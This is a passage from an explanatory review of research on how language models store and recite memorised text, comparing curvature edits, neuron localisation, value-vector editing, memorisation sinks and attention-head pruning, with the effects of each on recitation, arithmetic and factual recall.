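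The table shows how often the model still recited a memorised text exactly, which meant producing 48 tokens of a text from the training data or the last eight tokens of a famous quotation. The researchers did not use the quotations to choose their settings. Perplexity, measured here on ordinary text, is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training texts recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
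|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Flattest directions deleted (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Smallest components deleted (SVD) | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Selected weights deleted (BalancedSubnet) | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet uses a list of texts to forget to learn which individual weights to delete. It worked well on texts similar to those on the list but much less well on the quotations. The curvature edit finds the flat directions without such a list, although the researchers used memorised texts to choose which layers to edit. The edit also removed most of the quotations, which suggests that different memorised texts have something in common in the weights.

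Curvature may not be essential, however. Singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks the components of a matrix by size without using any data, and deleting the smallest ones worked about as well as the curvature edit. In the 1-billion-parameter version of the model, though, the curvature edit removed more quotations, leaving 27.7% intact compared with 39.6% for SVD.

The edit also makes the model noticeably worse at prediction. Perplexity rises from 19.04 to 22.84, so the probability of the right token falls by about a sixth on (geometric) average. Exact recitation is fragile because a single wrong token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time recites 48 tokens correctly about 95% of the time, but only about 9% of the time if its accuracy per token falls to 95%. Part of the large fall in recitation may therefore come from modest damage to many predictions.

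### Which abilities survive

Merullo and colleagues then tested what else the edit had damaged. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still answer questions from a text it was given, but it had lost part of its ability to answer them from memory. The figures for logic slightly overstate the model's ability, since some tasks have only two possible answers and guessing gets half of them right.

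Most of the damage to mathematics is to arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a set of harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions from the same benchmark stayed at about 26%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had memorised its sums, because flat directions may hold more than memorised examples. A direction is flat when few texts depend on it, whether or not it stores a training example. The addition circuits in other language models include narrow components, such as the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, that also help with new sums. Such a component will look flat on average if most text doesn't use it. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that flat directions could contain precise and sophisticated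 structure for arithmetic.

Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% relative to the original model on the chief executives of companies, but changed by only a few points on the largest cities of countries. The averaging argument predicts this, because a common fact contributes to the loss on many texts. However, the researchers ordered the relations by how often an earlier OLMo model had learned a linear structure for them, which is only a rough guide to frequency. Also, no linear method could decode the chief executive relation well in GPT-J, so frequency may not fully explain the difference.

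*CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation for the opposite purpose. When adding new information to a model, it changes the weights only in low-curvature directions to preserve the model's existing abilities. Changes in these directions have little effect on the model's output for most text, whatever those directions contain.

### A control with wrong labels

As a control, Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images, so that they knew which answers it had memorised.

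Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true one for 10.5%. After the researchers deleted the flattest directions in its first and last feedforward layers, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently kept the information it needed to classify the mislabelled images correctly, much as the addition models in *Reason to Rote* still computed correct sums before giving memorised wrong answers.

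This is the best evidence that the method removes memorisation rather than just damaging the network, since general damage would not raise accuracy on new images. But the task suits the method unusually well, because a random label conflicts with what the network has learned about similar images, so deleting it helps. A memorised paragraph of ordinary English mostly agrees with what the model has learned about English, so deleting it may also remove some of that knowledge.

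### Finding the neurons for one text

The curvature edit targets memorised content in bulk. To delete a single text, researchers have to find the weights responsible for it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five methods for finding those weights.

One of their tests has a known right answer. They chose 1% of a model's value vectors at random and trained only those until the model had memorised a definition of something new, such as a coronavirus variant. Each method then had to find the neurons those vectors belong to. When methods could select 1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, the method that did best overall found 36.8% of the right ones. It learns a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while the model can still reproduce the text. Integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge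 neurons, found 12.8%, and random guessing would find 1%.

These results make short lists of knowledge neurons harder to trust. But the method still found over a third of the right neurons, far more than expected by chance, and it found 76.4% when it could select 5% of the neurons.

Chang and colleagues also tested texts that the models had memorised in pretraining. Deleting the 0.5% of neurons that this method selected made Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target text, on average. But the deletion also affected other memorised texts, and none of the five methods could erase one text without affecting others. Neurons that are important for reciting one text are often important for reciting others.

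Deleting a neuron removes its whole output, including what it contributes to unrelated text. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead change the neuron's value vector. They calculate the change that best lowers the neuron's score for the next memorised token while keeping its scores for all other tokens as close as possible to their old values.

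The test used 634 continuations that OLMo-7B could reproduce. A text counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of choosing tokens, came close to the original. With at most five changes to value vectors per text, the new method left 24.5% of the texts recoverable, and with up to 20 changes it left 2.1%. An earlier method, REVS, left 32.0% recoverable and needed about 376 changes per text.

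The edits also affected other text that activates the same neurons. With five changes, the model failed on 19% of other contexts in which it had correctly predicted one of the edited tokens, compared with 4% for REVS. With 20 changes, it failed on 53%. Average performance on ordinary text and standard tests barely changed after the edits for a single text, so these measures would not have revealed the damage.

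The damage also built up with more edits. Perplexity started at 16.6 and had risen by 1.3 after edits for 50 texts and by about 53 after 100, with large differences depending on the order of the edits. REVS was much more stable, and it also removed more texts than the new method in three other models. Hakimi and colleagues do not claim that their edits remove the underlying information.

### How much of recitation is ordinary prediction?

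In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) suggest a reason deletion is so difficult. They continued training Pythia models from the same saved version, once with a set of new texts inserted into the data and once without.

About 25% of the tokens in the memorised sequences needed no memorisation, since the model that had not been trained on the texts also predicted them correctly. For the other tokens, the researchers tested whether the two models compute them in similar ways. They took the input to a layer in the model that had memorised the text and put it into the same layer of the other model. If the other model then produced the memorised token, its own layer had done the necessary computation without training on the text.

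The researchers also transferred the layer's output for comparison. Suppose the other model produces the token in 10% of cases with no transfer, in 35% when it receives the input, and in 50% when it receives the output. The layer's general weights then account for 25 of the 40 percentage points gained, or about 63%. This share was above 50% in most attention and feedforward layers of a 160-million-parameter model. It was around 30% in two early feedforward layers and two early attention layers, which probably store more of the memorised information.

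These figures concern only the next memorised token. Transferring activity from a single layer almost never made the other model produce four memorised tokens in a row, so no single layer's activity was enough to produce the whole continuation. The method also assumes that the two models represent text in compatible ways, which seems reasonable because they shared nearly all their training.

Better language models also memorised more easily. Later versions of the same model memorised longer sequences from the same number of repetitions, and ordinary text was usually easier to memorise than the same tokens in random order. General knowledge of English would explain the advantage of ordinary text, because a model that draws on it has less to store. A separate store for arbitrary strings would not obviously produce that advantage.

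Because so much of the computation is shared, different prompts can lead to the same memorised text. Huang and colleagues tested two methods that fine-tune a small model to forget particular texts. Given the original prompts, the fine-tuned model still reproduced 22% of the texts in full. When they shifted the start or end of a prompt or replaced words with similar ones, the share rose to 56%. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the prompts for their edited model, the average length of its exact matches rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. If a model fails to recite a text from one prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that the text is gone.

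### Separating the two during training

Memorised content may be hard to separate from general ability only because ordinary training mixes the two. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to keep them apart from the start of training.

Researchers trained a small model on simple children's stories, with 100 of the stories repeated 128 times. Deleting neurons afterwards to remove the repeated stories harmed the model more than deleting neurons to remove strings of random tokens. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent is biased towards memorising natural text by reusing general features, even when separate features are available.

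Assigning some neurons to memorisation is the obvious solution, but it made the model worse at predicting new stories. During training, repeated stories changed only these neurons, and all other stories changed only the rest. The model was worse even with all its neurons in place, because the general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still.

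The second problem arises because the memorisation neurons are also active on ordinary text. Suppose the right word needs a score of 5 and these neurons contribute 1. The general neurons then learn to contribute only 4, so removing the memorisation neurons leaves the score too low. Restricting which neurons learn a text therefore does not make the rest of the model independent of the memorisation neurons.

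Ghosal and colleagues solved this by changing which neurons are active. In their scheme, 70% of the feedforward neurons are always active and learn from every text. The others are "memorisation sinks", and each text activates its own fixed selection of about 30% of them. Training on other texts keeps overwriting text-specific information in the shared neurons. A text's own sinks are usually inactive during that training, so the information survives there. Because any given sink is usually inactive, the rest of the model can't come to rely on it.

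After the researchers removed all the sinks, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Some memorised information therefore remained in the shared neurons.

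The method has to recognise repetitions of the same text so that each one activates the same sinks. It still worked when 10% of repetitions were misidentified, but not when 50% were. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports success with a related approach that isolates information by source. Its model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size, and the two models recalled details from Wikipedia articles about equally well.

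These experiments show that a transformer can keep much of its memorised content apart from its general abilities with little downside. But they suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce this separation, since the researchers had to change the training to get it.

### What attention contributes

Merullo, Chang, Hakimi and Ghosal all changed only feedforward weights. Their results show that recitation depends on these weights but can't show how much it also depends on attention.

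Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, left the feedforward layers unchanged and removed attention heads that a model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. After they removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, the number of memorised sequences the model could reproduce fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

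The improvement probably reflects some adaptation to Wikipedia, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test arithmetic or factual recall. Removing heads at random also easily disrupts recitation. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 396 random heads cut the number of recited sequences from 20,000 to 4,326, while removing the selected heads cut it to 2,875. But removing the selected heads had a fairly specific effect on memorised text. It did not raise perplexity, whereas random removal raised it from 7.56 to 18.30. It also cut the average lead of the model's top token over the runner-up from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised text, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text.

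Eichin and colleagues likewise stopped Pythia-1B from reciting their sample of memorised sequences by setting a tiny share of its weights to zero, which only slightly increased loss on other text. Most of these weights were in attention layers, although the training signal for memorisation had been strongest in feedforward layers. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation. They note a similar result in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), which studied a model with 125 million parameters. But Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same sequences they tested, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model would also stop reciting other memorised texts.

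None of this means the texts are stored in attention. If attention brings together the words that identify a passage and a feedforward layer supplies the next word, disabling either one stops the recitation. Huang and colleagues found that models could memorise new texts even with their attention heads frozen, so attention can help a model recite a text using only what it learned from other texts.

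### Separate stores, a shared mechanism or a spectrum?

The evidence from ordinary language models doesn't support a separate store for memorised content. If there were one, deleting it shouldn't make a model worse at adding numbers, and a model that had never seen a text shouldn't be able to supply half of a layer's contribution to reciting it. But the evidence doesn't fit a single shared mechanism either. If exact recitation is unusually fragile, a shared mechanism could explain why the curvature edit damages it, but not why the edit also damages short sums and mostly spares logical reasoning.

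The weights are better described as a spectrum than as two separate parts, with widely used computations at one end and rarely used ones at the other. Memorised passages tend to fall near the rarely used end, but so do uncommon facts and parts of arithmetic. The position of a piece of the weights on the spectrum therefore seems to reflect how much of the data depends on it, which is related to, but not the same as, whether it generalises.

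One could test whether curvature tracks memorisation itself or how often the model uses something by comparing a text memorised from thousands of copies with a rule that applies to only a few kinds of text. Deleting the flattest directions should damage the text more if curvature tracks memorisation, and the rule more if it tracks frequency of use. In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, the model could still reproduce quotations more often than other memorised texts after the deletion, perhaps because famous quotations appear in many places. But it had to produce only eight tokens of each quotation, instead of 48 for the other texts, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.
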